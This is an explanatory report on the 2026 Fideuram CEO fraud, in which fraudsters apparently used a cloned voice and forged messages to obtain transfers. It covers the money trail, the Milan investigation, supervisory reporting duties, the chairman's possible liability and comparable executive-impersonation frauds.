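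In the Fideuram case, this kind of tracing has found very little of the money. According to Williams, investigators followed the converted money to an account at the online casino Stake.com in the name of the man now under investigation. At least $4,260 arrived there, which is roughly €3,700 at the exchange rate Reuters used, or about one ten-thousandth of the missing sum.

Large recoveries can still come years later. In 2022 American authorities seized about 94,000 bitcoins that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, after they found the private keys in a suspect's online storage. Most of those coins had stayed where investigators could see them. Fideuram's chances depend on whether its money has too, and the Malta route suggests that these fraudsters were prepared to keep moving it.

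Italy has also changed its rules on seized cryptocurrency. Coinlabs' *Decreto 186/2026* (2026) reports that the decree regulates such seizures and creates a service to manage the assets within the Fondo unico giustizia, the state fund that holds seized money. The decree could affect what a victim eventually receives, because bitcoin's price can change a great deal between the seizure and the end of a case, but it does not make the coins easier to find.

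### The charge in the half-year accounts

Fideuram's accounts for the first half of 2026 include a €38 million charge that the newspaper *La Verità* linked to the fraud. According to Zazoom's digest of the newspaper's article, the bank's half-year report also refers to "rischi operativi crescenti connessi a fenomeni di frode" (growing operational risks connected with fraud). The link is convincing because the charge falls between the two published figures for the missing money, €36 million and €39.5 million.

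The size of the charge also suggests that Fideuram expected to recover the €13.1 million frozen in Portugal and perhaps a little more. According to the decree, the bank had yet to recover €52.6 million, nearly €15 million more than the €38 million it charged. This assumes that the €38 million is a pre-tax figure, which fits better than an after-tax one. Italian banks pay roughly a third of their profits in tax, so an after-tax charge of €38 million would imply a loss of about €57 million, more than the bank had outstanding.

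The €38 million charge is small next to the group's profits. It equals about 4% of the €868 million that Intesa's private banking division earned in the same six months, or eight days of the division's profit. Intesa as a whole earned about €8.7 billion in 2024, and at that rate it earns the amount of the charge in less than two days. Both comparisons slightly overstate the burden if the loss is tax-deductible.

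The figure could change in later accounts. Fideuram would have to recognise a further loss of up to €13.1 million if a court awarded the frozen money to someone else, and could reverse part of the charge if investigators recovered some of the bitcoin.

An insurance payment would also reduce the loss. Banks commonly insure against crime, and some policies cover payments that staff are tricked into making, though often with a lower limit than for theft or hacking. Neither Reuters nor il Giornale mentions a policy at Fideuram. The charge does not rule one out, because international accounting rules allow a company to count an expected reimbursement only when it is virtually certain to receive it. A claim that an insurer was still examining in June would not have met that test.

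## Who is investigating, and who is under investigation?

Milan's public prosecutors are investigating the fraud with the carabinieri, one of Italy's national police forces. They suspect a 48-year-old Israeli citizen of aggravated fraud and impersonation, and have identified no other suspects. Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive was under investigation when the case became public in September 2026, according to Reuters' sources. The bank's supervisors almost certainly learned of the loss long before the public did, but the main press reports describe no action by them.

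### The Milan case

The case began with Fideuram's complaint. For most frauds, Italian prosecutors can't proceed unless the victim files a complaint within three months. Il Giornale names the prosecutors as Barbara Benzi and Alfonso Serritiello, coordinated by Eugenio Fusco. Benzi is also investigating one of the two other Milan bank frauds involving cloned voices, so she is well placed to notice an account or telephone number that appears in both cases.

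Fideuram discovered the fraud on 25 February, and Judge Sonia Mancini signed the seizure decree in May. Mancini is a judge for preliminary investigations, who rules on prosecutors' requests before any trial but does not run the inquiry.

To obtain a preventive seizure, prosecutors must show that the facts they describe would amount to a crime, and that leaving the money with its holder could make the consequences worse or help someone commit another crime. They don't need the serious evidence against a particular person that Italian law requires for pre-trial detention. The judge normally decides on the prosecutors' papers alone, and anyone whose property the order affects then has ten days to ask a panel of judges to review it.

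Mancini could therefore have frozen the money in Portugal even without a suspect. Her decree is the fullest account of the fraud, but it gives the prosecutors' version, which she found plausible enough to justify a freeze. No defence lawyer had challenged that version when she signed.

### Help from other countries

Neither Reuters nor il Giornale names the Portuguese authorities that helped the Milan prosecutors or lists the requests the prosecutors sent abroad. Investigators traced part of the money through Malta, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and a Canadian payment platform, which shows where the prosecutors needed evidence.

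Within most of the EU, prosecutors obtain bank records from another country by sending a European Investigation Order, a standard form that the authorities there normally have to act on. Those authorities have 30 days to accept it and another 90 to carry it out. Canada is outside this system, so prosecutors in Milan would have to request records under a treaty. Stake.com, the online casino where the trail ended, is licensed in Curaçao, where the EU procedure does not apply either.

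The investigators seem to have moved faster than these procedures usually allow. Williams reports that they found the suspect by following the converted money, and his name was already in the May decree. Three investigation orders sent one after another could have taken almost a year if each country had used all the time it was allowed. The police or the national units that analyse suspicious payments probably exchanged information directly, which is quicker, and made formal requests only for the evidence that a court could use. The investigators could trace the bitcoin without a request to another country.

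### What being "under investigation" means

The Italian term for a suspect is *indagato*, meaning a person whose name prosecutors have entered in their register of reported crimes. They must enter a name once they have some evidence against that person. The entry gives the suspect rights, including the right to a lawyer during questioning, but it is neither a charge nor a finding of guilt.

The entry also starts a time limit, normally one year, which a judge can extend. Because the suspect already appears in the May decree, his year will end by May 2027. Unless the prosecutors get an extension, they will then have to seek a trial or ask a judge to close the case.

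*Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all’ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), Zazoom's digest of an article on the news site Open, quotes the decree as listing the Israeli under investigation "in concorso con ignoti" (together with persons unknown). Zazoom Social News's digest of an *Il Fatto Quotidiano* article describes him as an IT specialist. Reuters' source said he lives outside Europe. None of these reports mentions an arrest or includes a response from him.

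### Computer fraud or aggravated fraud?

Reuters, citing one of its two sources, reports that prosecutors suspect the man of computer fraud. The digests of Open and *Il Fatto Quotidiano* give the offence as aggravated fraud, and Open adds impersonation. The Italian version is more likely to be correct, because both papers appear to have drawn on the decree, which Open quotes and *Il Fatto* describes.

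Ordinary fraud also fits the facts better. In Italian law, ordinary fraud (*truffa*) means deceiving a person into a harmful act, while computer fraud (*frode informatica*) means interfering with a computer system or its data. The fraudsters deceived two men at Fideuram and, as far as anyone has reported, did not tamper with the bank's systems. Reuters' source may have meant a fraud committed using computers.

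The difference has little effect on the possible sentence, since the aggravated forms that best fit this case carry up to five years in prison under either offence. A 2024 law made it an aggravating factor to commit fraud remotely with digital tools that hide the fraudster's identity, which fairly describes the false WhatsApp messages. Italy's law on artificial intelligence, in force since October 2025, added another for crimes that used AI as an "insidious means". A cloned voice would be an obvious example, but prosecutors would have to prove that software had produced it. The published summaries of the accusation don't mention this provision.

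They don't mention money laundering either, although it carries a heavier penalty of four to twelve years in prison. Italian law reserves that offence for people who handle the proceeds of a crime they took no part in, and the prosecutors have treated the suspect as a member of the group that carried out the fraud. The only public evidence against him concerns where some of the money went, which would be equally consistent with laundering.

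### How much money leads to the suspect?

The two published figures for how much the suspect received differ by a factor of about a thousand. According to Zazoom's digest of Open, he received almost €4 million, converted into cryptocurrency. Williams reports that at least $4,260 reached the Stake.com account in the suspect's name.

Both figures could be right if the larger one is the money that investigators followed to two Bitcoin wallets and the smaller one, $4,260, is what went from those wallets to the casino. Investigators would then have been able to get a customer's name from the casino payment, which they couldn't get from the public ledger. Open would have attributed everything in the wallets to him, which is correct only if he controlled them.

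Alternatively, both figures may refer to the same sum, and someone may have dropped three zeros from one of them. At the exchange rate Reuters used, $4.26 million is about €3.7 million, which a journalist could well call "almost €4 million". The first explanation is somewhat better because Williams remarks on how small the sum is, but only the text of the decree could settle the question.

The case against him would be much stronger if he controlled €4 million of the stolen money than if the sum was a casino deposit of a few thousand dollars. Such a deposit could be his share, but it could also be a payment from someone who owed him money, or someone else may have opened the account with his documents. Williams notes that it has not been established whether he controlled the account or what role he had in the fraud.

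### The reported American conviction

Williams also reports that the suspect's name appears in US Department of Justice archives. A man of that name was arrested in Israel, extradited to the United States and pleaded guilty to taking part in a ring that impersonated company executives. In 2018 a court sentenced him to 43 months in prison. His accomplices had persuaded employees to send money for supposedly confidential deals, including takeovers, and the scheme brought in over a million dollars.

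This is a second-hand summary of the department's account, and it links the two men only by name. Comparing their ages would be a simple further check, since the Milan suspect would have been about 40 in 2018. The prison term doesn't rule out their being the same person, because even a full 43 months starting at the end of 2018 would have ended in mid-2022.

Even if they are the same man, the conviction does not prove that he was involved in the Fideuram fraud. It would show that he had once worked with people who used this method, which could reasonably lead investigators to look harder at him. But they would still have to connect him to the messages, the telephone call or the accounts used in February 2026.

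### A similar case in New York

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three people over frauds that closely resemble the one at Fideuram. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice or image and told employees they needed help with a confidential transaction. They then allegedly directed the employees to lawyers at large international firms, whom they also impersonated. The frauds allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026, the month of Fideuram's transfers, and cost companies more than $129 million. Police arrested the three in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September.

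ABC News does not mention Fideuram. The Milan suspect does not appear to be one of the three defendants, who are 41, 42 and 54. The American total is also unlikely to include everything Fideuram sent. ABC News lists losses for six victims that add up to about $32 million, which leaves about $97 million for all the others, less than the roughly $108 million Fideuram transferred. The total could still include the roughly $45 million Fideuram is missing.

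The resemblance gives investigators in Milan and New York good reason to compare their evidence. But it is a weak sign of a common culprit, because fraudsters have used the story of a secret deal for years, as the 2018 case shows.

### The executives' position

Two other accounts are consistent with what Reuters' sources said about Fideuram's executives. Il Giornale mentions one name in the prosecutors' register, and Williams reports that the decree identifies only one suspect. All three accounts describe the situation in September, and prosecutors can add names later.

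On the known facts, it would have been surprising to find Molesini or the head of finance in the register, because fraud requires intent and being deceived through carelessness is not a crime in Italy. To pursue either of them for the fraud, prosecutors would need evidence that they had knowingly helped. Civil courts decide whether careless executives owe the bank compensation. The fraudsters knew who arranged payments at Fideuram, which is a good reason to check whether they had inside help, but no published evidence suggests that they did.

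Executives can also commit a crime by hiding a fraud from their bank's supervisors. The Italian Civil Code prohibits fraudulently concealing facts from supervisors or deliberately obstructing them by withholding required reports. None of the reports on the case suggests that anyone at Fideuram did this.

### What Fideuram had to tell its supervisors

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises Intesa and the banks in its group, through a team that includes staff from the Bank of Italy. EU capital rules require these banks to record their operational losses, including fraud by outsiders, and to report them to supervisors periodically. A €95 million fraud would be hard to miss in these reports, but they might have arrived months after it.

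Italian banking law provides a faster route by requiring a bank's statutory auditors to tell the Bank of Italy without delay about anything that may be an irregularity in how the bank is run. Eleven payments based on false WhatsApp messages and forged documents arguably fit that description.

The ECB assesses whether new directors at the banks it directly supervises are suitable, so it would have reviewed Paolo Grandi's appointment as chairman in the spring, within weeks of the fraud. The review would have given it another chance to ask questions, and a natural one would have been why his predecessor had left.

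The strictest deadlines are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It then has 72 hours to send a fuller report and another month for a final one. Intesa's banks report to the Bank of Italy, which passes the information to the ECB. If DORA applied to the fraud, Fideuram's first notice was due by 26 February, the day after BPI's warning.

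It is doubtful that DORA applied. Its main definition of an incident covers events that compromise the security of a bank's network and information systems, and the fraudsters didn't need to break into any. A second definition covers payment-related incidents that harm payment services or the authenticity of payment data, "whether ICT-related or not" (ICT is information and communication technology). The fraud probably doesn't meet that definition either, because Fideuram's staff entered the payments they meant to enter, and only the reason for making them was false. Someone could still argue that the forged instructions made the payment data inauthentic.

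A loss of €100,000 is enough to meet one of the tests for a major incident, but those tests apply only if the event counts as an incident at all. A cautious bank would probably have notified the Bank of Italy anyway, since an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missing one.

### What Intesa had to tell investors

Consob, the Italian markets regulator, enforces Intesa's duty to publish information that could significantly move its share price. The eventual loss was probably too small to trigger that duty. In the first hours after BPI's warning, Intesa could not know how much money would be recovered, so the fairest test is the full €95 million, which Intesa earns in about four days at its 2024 rate of profit. An investor might have cared more about the weakness in Fideuram's controls than about the money, but it would still be hard to show that the news was likely to move the share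 price significantly.

A company may delay publishing price-sensitive information to protect a legitimate interest, such as tracing stolen money. But if the information leaks, the company must publish it as soon as possible. On the day *Corriere*'s article appeared, Intesa still declined to comment. This suggests that Intesa did not consider the loss price-sensitive and had not been relying on the permission to delay. Consob could disagree and order Intesa to publish more.

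### Have the supervisors acted?

Reuters and il Giornale reported no statement or action by the ECB, the Bank of Italy or Consob in their coverage of the disclosure. This is weak evidence that they did nothing, because secrecy rules limit what supervisors can say about individual banks. They can question managers, inspect a bank and require it to change its payment controls without telling the public.

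Penalties are easier to see because the supervisors normally publish them. Penalty proceedings often take more than a year, so a penalty for the events of February 2026 would probably not appear before 2027.

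## Can the bank make the people who approved the transfers pay?

Under Italian law, Fideuram has until March 2031 to sue Paolo Molesini for damages. It would have a good argument that he was careless, because he acted on a message from an unfamiliar number and apparently never called its supposed sender. Holding him responsible for the whole loss would be harder, because the bank's own staff and procedures then let the transfers through. A claim against the head of finance looks even weaker.

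### Has the bank taken any action?

On the day the fraud became public, il Giornale wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the bank had not begun any action against Molesini. Later coverage, most of it from the following two weeks, mentions no claim either. A claim may still exist, because a bank can privately demand compensation from a former director or negotiate with him.

Fideuram also hasn't lost its right to sue by staying quiet. An Italian company can give up or settle a claim against a director only if its shareholders expressly vote to do so. If Molesini left with an agreement that the bank would not pursue him, that agreement also needed their vote.

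### What would the bank have to prove?

Article 2392 of the Civil Code requires directors to act with the care that their office and their particular skills demand. A court would therefore ask what a careful bank chairman would have done, and expect more of Molesini because he had run Fideuram for five years. The bank wouldn't have to show that he was reckless or dishonest, because ordinary carelessness is enough.

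*Onere della prova e inadempimento nell'azione sociale di responsabilità* (Meo, 2023) explains that Italian lawyers treat a director's liability to the company as contractual. The company has to identify the duty that the director breached and prove that the breach caused it a loss. The director then has to show that he was not at fault, so the company doesn't need to prove his state of mind.

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not judge whether a director's management decision was wise, even if it turned out badly. But the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, limited the rule in *Cassazione civile, sez. I, 22 giugno 2017, n. 15470* (2017). A decision must have been reasonable when the director made it, and a court can consider whether he neglected precautions, checks and information. Molesini would struggle to rely on the rule because the complaint against him is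 that he left out a check.

The loss is fairly easy to prove. It consists of the missing €39.5 million, plus the money frozen in Portugal if Fideuram never gets it back. The bank could not claim for the Hong Kong money if that money has already been returned, as Williams reports.

Most of the missing money left on Tuesday 24 February, so that day matters most for the size of any award. If a judge accepted that Molesini could reasonably have believed the story on Monday but thought he should have checked it overnight, Molesini would still be liable for most of the loss.

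### Who decides to sue, and by when?

The claim belongs to Fideuram, because the stolen money came from its own treasury. Shareholders and outsiders can sue a director on their own behalf only for harm the director did directly to them, according to Impresa in un giorno's *The Civil Liability of the Company Administrators*, a page on an Italian government portal for businesses.

Legalmondo's *Directors’ Liability in Italy* explains that the shareholders' meeting normally decides whether to sue. Intesa owns Fideuram, so in effect Intesa would decide. The statutory auditors can also start the action without the owner's approval if two thirds of them agree, according to Gabassi's *Italian and European Company Law*. Auditors chosen by the parent company may be reluctant to do this against its wishes, but they could face claims themselves if they neglected their duties.

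The company can sue a director for up to five years after the director leaves office. Molesini resigned on 12 March 2026, so that period ends in March 2031.

The next natural occasion for shareholders to vote on a claim is the spring 2027 meeting that will approve the 2026 accounts. They can vote on a claim there even if it isn't on the agenda, as long as it concerns events in the financial year under discussion, as the February transfers do. The minutes of that meeting also go to the public companies register, so outsiders could find out about a vote.

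Italy has changed its company law since the fraud. The government's *Decreto legislativo 27 marzo 2026, n. 47* (2026) reforms the Civil Code's rules on companies, among others. It appeared in the official gazette on 14 April, about seven weeks after the last transfer. New Italian laws don't normally apply to earlier conduct, so a court should judge Molesini by the duties he had in February. The new rules could still affect the procedure for a later vote.

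### Was Molesini careless?

Fideuram's best argument is that one telephone call would have prevented the loss. According to Williams, Molesini had noticed the unfamiliar number, and calling the one he had for Messina would have taken a minute. The demand for secrecy is a poor excuse for not calling, because the secret supposedly came from Messina.

He also can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen the trick. By 10 February, about two weeks before the fraud, ABI, the Italian banking association, had a guide online that warned bank customers about cloned voices and callers who demand urgent transfers. Intesa's own customer leaflet, *Digital Security*, advises caution with unknown phone numbers. A court would probably expect the chairman of a private bank to be at least as careful as its customers.

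These warnings don't quite describe Molesini's situation, though. ABI's example of a cloned voice is a relative who claims to be in danger, whereas he heard the voice of a business lawyer discussing a deal. General advice to the public also doesn't set the legal standard for a director. It mainly shows that the risk was well known.

The request would have been odd even if Messina had made it. Fideuram and Intesa are separate companies with separate boards, and the Civil Code requires a subsidiary to record detailed reasons for decisions that its parent has influenced, which would include using Fideuram's cash for an Intesa acquisition. A careful chairman might therefore have asked for a board resolution, or at least for the chief executive's involvement, without suspecting fraud.

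In his defence, Molesini could point out that the familiar voice and the forged documents looked like confirmation. Judges also have to assess his conduct by what he knew in February, and people easily overrate warning signs once they know the outcome.

The weakness in this defence is that all the confirmation came from the people who wanted the money. The lawyer had telephoned Molesini and supplied the documents, and Molesini does not appear to have contacted anyone independently. He could reply that the voice seemed independent, because he knew the man it belonged to, and that few people in early 2026 would have doubted a familiar voice on the telephone. The strength of that reply depends partly on how good the imitation was.

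Based on the published facts, a court would probably find that Molesini breached his duty. He has a better chance of disputing that the breach caused the loss. He didn't send the money himself, and a bank has a finance department and payment procedures partly to prevent one person's mistake from causing a large loss. He could argue that those procedures should have stopped a false order from anyone, including the chairman. Italian law lets a court reduce damages when the injured party's own fault contributed to the loss, and he would surely ask for that.

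### What powers did the chairman have?

Reuters reports that Molesini instructed his finance department to arrange the transfers, but not whether he had the authority to do so. Fideuram's articles of association and its board's resolutions on who may authorise payments would probably settle more of the case than any other missing documents.

A bank chairman in Italy doesn't normally approve transfers. Under the Civil Code, he calls board meetings, sets the agenda and makes sure the directors have the information they need. The Bank of Italy's governance rules also require him to be non-executive and to stay out of day-to-day management, even informally. He may well have the power to sign for the bank, but Mondaq's *Directors' management and representation powers pursuant to Italian company law reform* distinguishes the authority to represent a company from the power to decide what it does.

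Many Italian banks' articles let the chairman take an urgent decision on the chief executive's proposal and inform the board afterwards. If Fideuram's articles contain such a clause, the fraudsters' story fitted it rather well, because it described an urgent matter and the head of finance had a message that seemed to come from a chief executive. It would then matter whether the impostor was posing as the head of Fideuram or of Intesa, which Williams leaves unclear.

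If Molesini had no power to order payments, his breach is easier to prove because he overstepped his role. But it is harder to show that he caused the loss, since the bank's staff should have refused the order. If he did have the power, the link between his order and the loss is clear, but the bank has to rely on his failure to check to prove a breach.

The bank's internal rules would also help, as would telephone and email records. The rules should show how large a payment the head of finance could release and whose approval he needed. The records should show whether Molesini tried to reach Messina or told any colleague about the request.

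### Could the bank claim from the head of finance?

The head of finance is probably an employee, and the rules for employees are different. Article 2104 of the Civil Code requires an employee to work with the care his job demands and to follow the instructions of his employer and superiors. An employer can claim damages for a breach, normally within ten years, and doesn't need a shareholders' vote. It has to prove to a labour court that the employee was careless and that his carelessness caused a loss.

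Fideuram could argue that checking large payments was his job, not the chairman's. Warnings aimed at companies also fit his position better than Molesini's. For example, *Business E-mail Compromise (BEC)*, from the Italian bank Banco Desio, tells businesses to distrust urgent requests and always verify before acting. He also had three days and eleven payments in which to ask questions.

His defence is stronger than the chairman's if Williams's summary of the seizure decree is right. The fraudsters had deceived him too, but unlike Molesini, he also had an order from a real senior figure at his own bank.

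That defence again depends on the chairman's powers. An employee must obey the people above him in the hierarchy, and a non-executive chairman may not be one of them. The fraudsters' message to the head of finance would have addressed this by making the chairman's request appear to have a chief executive's authority too. A claim against the head of finance would be very hard to win if he followed the bank's written procedure for payments of this size, but the case against him would be much stronger if he bypassed a second approval because of the secrecy.

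Dismissal is a separate question from damages. An Italian employer must bring a disciplinary charge promptly once it knows the facts, and a charge first made many months after February could fail for that reason alone. Senior managers have weaker protection against dismissal than other staff. If a court finds their dismissal unfair, they usually get compensation rather than their jobs back.

### Could other directors be liable?

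The other board members probably face little risk of liability for the payments themselves. The fraud lasted only three days and was carried out under a pretext of secrecy. *The Liability Of Non-Executive Directors* (Lombardini, 2018) describes a 2016 judgment in which the Court of Cassation held that directors without operational powers aren't liable merely for a general failure to supervise. The claimant has to show that they failed to keep themselves properly informed. This ruling would not protect Molesini, because the complaint against him concerns something he did.

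Lino Mainolfi, the chief executive, is in a different position. According to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), executive directors must ensure that a company's organisation is adequate for its nature and size. If the payment procedures were poor, Fideuram could in theory have a claim against the people responsible for them. One successful fraud doesn't prove the procedures were poor, and nobody has publicly accused Mainolfi of anything.

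### Can being deceived count against a bank director?

Being deceived doesn't disqualify anyone from running a bank, but supervisors can consider the circumstances. The lecture slides *Companies limited by shares* note that the Civil Code sets no specific fitness requirements for company directors in general and leaves them to special laws for certain kinds of company. For banks, the main rules are Article 26 of the banking law and a 2020 ministerial decree, which require directors to have a good reputation, sufficient experience, competence and enough time for the job.

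The decree lists events that can count against a person's reputation. Several concern crimes and penalties, but the list also includes a final court order to pay damages for conduct in a previous post at a bank, and removal from a board for just cause. The bank, and then the supervisor, must judge how serious the matter was and whether it threatens sound management, so neither event automatically excludes the person.

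A resignation for personal reasons is not on the list, so the way Molesini left and the absence of a lawsuit matter for his career as well as his finances. If Fideuram sued and won, the ruling could count against him whenever he sought another post at a bank. Without a ruling, a supervisor could still ask about the events of February 2026 and consider whether they cast doubt on his judgement. He could answer that he had made one mistake in a long career, under pressure from skilled criminals.

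The decree requires larger banks to assess the suitability of their chief financial officer as well as that of their directors. Fideuram's head of finance may fall under that rule, and in his case the assessment could concern a job he still holds.

### Why might a bank choose not to sue?

Fideuram has not explained why it took no action, but a bank in its position would have several reasons to hesitate. The first is that it might not collect much, since few people, even well-paid bankers, could pay €39.5 million. Legal costs, though small compared with the loss, might be large compared with what Molesini owns.

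Directors' liability insurance could make a claim more worthwhile. These policies usually cover carelessness but not deliberate wrongdoing, which would suit this case. But they limit how much they pay, and some exclude claims that a company brings against its own directors. Most also require that the claim be made, or the insurer warned of it, while the policy is in force. A bank that wanted to keep this option would have to notify its insurer early, and could do so privately.

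A trial would also draw public attention to the bank's controls. To defend himself, Molesini would ask who else had approved the payments, what the limits were and why the first seven transfers raised no alarm inside Fideuram. He could try to bring the head of finance and the chief executive into the case so that they would share liability for any damages. Fideuram would be arguing in public that its procedures were sound and that a WhatsApp message had still got past them. Each hearing would remind clients of the fraud, and supervisors could read the evidence.

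The bank also has reasons to pursue the claim. Intesa's directors have duties to its shareholders and would need to justify abandoning a claim worth tens of millions of euros. Other executives might take more care if they knew the bank would pursue a colleague who hadn't. The five-year limit makes it reasonable to wait, because by 2031 the bank should know whether it will recover the frozen money and whether investigators have found any of the rest.

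An insurer could sue Molesini even if Fideuram chose not to. If the bank has crime insurance and the insurer pays, the insurer normally takes over the bank's right to sue whoever was responsible, up to the amount paid. Some policies bar such claims against the insured company's own directors and staff.

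## What happened to executives deceived in similar frauds?

Companies have dismissed senior managers after similar frauds, but courts have sometimes been more lenient with them. The Austrian aerospace supplier FACC removed its chief executive and finance chief in 2016, and Pathé's Dutch cinema business did the same in 2018. An Austrian court later rejected FACC's claim for damages against the former chief executive, and a Dutch court ruled that Pathé should not have dismissed its finance chief on the spot. Two other banks under investigation in Milan fell for similar tricks in May 2026, but the consequences for their staff are not public. These cases are few and were chosen because they became public, so they cannot show how common dismissal is.

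### The two other Milan investigations

Both frauds date from May 2026 and came to light in September, according to Businessonline.it's *Dopo i presidenti di Banca Intesa e Fideuram, altra 2 banche truffate* (2026). The banks filed the complaints, and il Giornale reports that each investigation already has suspects.

In the larger case, a bank manager received emails from an address that seemed to belong to one of the bank's employees. She thought she was dealing with a colleague and authorised payments of more than €23.8 million. The money passed through accounts in Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and a Milan judge had some of it frozen at a bank in Barcelona. In the other case, a smaller bank sent about €2 million, part of which investigators traced to Croatia.

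*La Stampa* named the victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. If that is right, Banca Ifis presumably sent the €24 million, since the other victim was the smaller of the two. But Businessonline.it notes that no official source has named the larger victim, and it treats the press identification as unconfirmed.

It is also uncertain whether AI was used in the €24 million case. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *CEO Fraud* (2026) attributes both frauds to cloned voices and false emails, and il Giornale puts voice cloning at the centre of both. But Businessonline.it finds clear evidence only of false emails in the €24 million case. This matters in judging the manager, because a familiar voice on the telephone would be a better excuse than an email address.

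It is hard to say whether her mistake was worse than Molesini's. A colleague can't order a manager to send millions abroad, so she was probably under less pressure to obey than someone who believed the head of the group was writing to him. But an email from a colleague is also more ordinary than a WhatsApp message about a secret acquisition, so it gives less reason for suspicion.

Reports differ on how much money was recovered. Zazoom's *Non solo Fideuram* (2026), a digest of the *Il Fatto Quotidiano* article, says almost all of it was recovered in both cases, while il Giornale writes that the banks recovered only part. Some of the difference may come from counting frozen money as recovered, as many newspapers did in the Fideuram case.

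Il Giornale mentions no action against the manager or against anyone at the smaller bank. This is only weak evidence that they kept their jobs, because an Italian bank can discipline or dismiss a manager without announcing it.

### FACC

At the end of 2015, fraudsters tricked FACC, which makes aircraft parts for customers such as Airbus and Boeing, into sending about €54 million to foreign accounts. The sum was almost a tenth of FACC's annual revenue. An employee had followed emailed instructions from someone posing as the chief executive, Walter Stephan, according to press reports cited in The Local's *Austrian firm fires CEO after €50-million cyber scam* (2016).

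FACC disclosed the fraud in January 2016 and dismissed its finance chief, Minfen Gu, the following month. In May, the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees an Austrian company's managers, removed Stephan with immediate effect and announced that he had "severely violated his duties".

The fraudsters impersonated Stephan, and the published accounts do not say that he was deceived. His counterpart in the Fideuram case is Carlo Messina, whose name the fraudsters used, rather than Molesini, who believed them. FACC sued Stephan and Gu for €10 million, alleging that they had not done enough to protect the company from the fraud, according to Zawya's *FACC sues former CEO, CFO for 11mln over cyber fraud failings*. Both denied the allegations.

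The court in Ried im Innkreis, where FACC is based, rejected the claim against Stephan. By then FACC had increased the amount it was seeking, according to *Austrian court rejects FACC lawsuit against ex-CEO in cyber fraud case*. FACC lost even though Austrian law gives the company an advantage by requiring a board member to prove that he acted with proper care, so the outcome is a warning for any company thinking of suing.

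FACC may still have been right to dismiss him. A supervisory board has to decide whether it still trusts the chief executive to run the company, while a court can award damages only for a breach of duty that caused a measurable loss.

FACC also waited years to recover part of its money. Chinese and Austrian authorities froze about €10.8 million in China in early 2016. The money reached the Higher Regional Court of Vienna in 2019, and FACC received it after about six more years of proceedings, according to the company's *Fake President Incident*. FACC's law firm, Wolf Theiss (2025), announced the repayment on 10 April 2025, more than nine years after the fraud.

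FACC had already counted the frozen money as an asset, so the repayment brought in cash but no profit. It had recorded a loss of €41.9 million from the fraud, close to the roughly €43 million it had sent abroad and failed to freeze. Fideuram seems to have treated its frozen money the same way. Because Portugal is in the EU, Fideuram should get its €13.1 million back faster than FACC was repaid, but repayment can still take years.

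### Pathé

The fraud at Pathé in the Netherlands resembles Fideuram's more closely. In March 2018 the managing director of the Dutch business received emails that appeared to come from the head of its French parent company. They described a confidential acquisition in Dubai and asked the Dutch company to pay for it in stages. Over about three weeks, she and the finance chief sent more than €19 million.

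The fraudsters used emails rather than a cloned voice. As at Fideuram, they relied on two senior people at the subsidiary, neither of whom knew that the other had no independent confirmation.

Pathé suspended and then dismissed both executives. It thought they should have noticed the warning signs, but did not accuse them of taking part in the fraud. The finance chief challenged his dismissal, and the Amsterdam District Court gave its judgment on 31 October 2018.

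Pathé had used summary dismissal, which under Dutch law takes effect at once, stops the employee's pay and requires an urgent reason. The court held that his conduct did not justify this, but it still ended his contract from 1 December and ordered the company to pay his salary until then.

This is probably a better guide to the position of Fideuram's head of finance than to Molesini's. Both men were finance chiefs, and Fideuram's is probably an employee too, whereas a chairman has no protection comparable to an employee's.

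### Less senior staff

The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in Hong Kong in 2024, when an employee in its finance department made fifteen transfers after a video conference with a fake finance chief. Arup has not announced that it dismissed the employee, but it had little reason to announce anything either way, because companies don't publish staff changes below senior management.

In a smaller Scottish case, an employee of Peebles Media Group, a Glasgow publisher, paid out nearly £200,000 in 2015 in response to emails that seemed to come from the managing director. The company dismissed her and then sued her for the roughly £108,000 it had lost after a partial refund. In *Peebles Media Group v Reilly* (2019), the Court of Session in Edinburgh rejected the claim. The employee had received no training in spotting this kind of fraud, which made it harder to blame her for missing it.

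The Peebles case shows that companies also dismiss less senior employees for being deceived. As at FACC and Pathé, the company was harsher than the court.

### The false defence minister

The Italian victims of an earlier voice-cloning fraud did not answer to an employer. In early 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked leading businesspeople for money to ransom Italians held in the Middle East. The request was topical because Iran had just released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala, according to The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation*.

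Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million as a private individual, so nobody could dismiss him over it. The fraudsters then allegedly asked him for another million. Investigators found the first payment in Dutch accounts belonging to two suspects, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history*.

Molesini could cite Moratti's case to argue that anyone might have believed the call, since decades in business didn't protect Moratti from a convincing voice. But the fraudsters also approached Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada and Marco Tronchetti Provera of Pirelli, among others, and Moratti's is the only payment that either report describes. A Ferrari executive also became suspicious in 2024 when a caller posing as the company's chief executive asked him to prepare a large payment for a deal in China. The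 bank could use these examples to argue that other executives weren't deceived by similar approaches.

### What separates the dismissals from the other cases?

| Victim | Amount sent | Who acted on the false request | What the company did | What a court decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACC | €54m | An employee | Dismissed the chief executive and finance chief | Rejected the damages claim against the chief executive |
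| Pathé Netherlands | Over €19m | The managing director and finance chief | Dismissed both | Overturned the finance chief's summary dismissal but ended his contract |
| Arup | About $25m | A finance employee | Has announced no dismissal | No known ruling |
| Peebles Media Group | Nearly £0.2m | An employee | Dismissed and sued her | Rejected the damages claim |
| Larger Milan bank | Over €23.8m | A manager | Not reported | Investigation continuing |
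| Smaller Milan bank | About €2m | Not reported | Not reported | Investigation continuing |

Rank seems to matter, partly because senior executives are responsible for other people's mistakes. At FACC, the two executives lost their posts over a payment that an employee had made. At Pathé, the two executives who fell for the emails also ran the company whose procedures let the payments through, so it is unclear which failing counted for more. Molesini was the most senior person deceived at Fideuram, but as a non-executive chairman he did not run its payment system.

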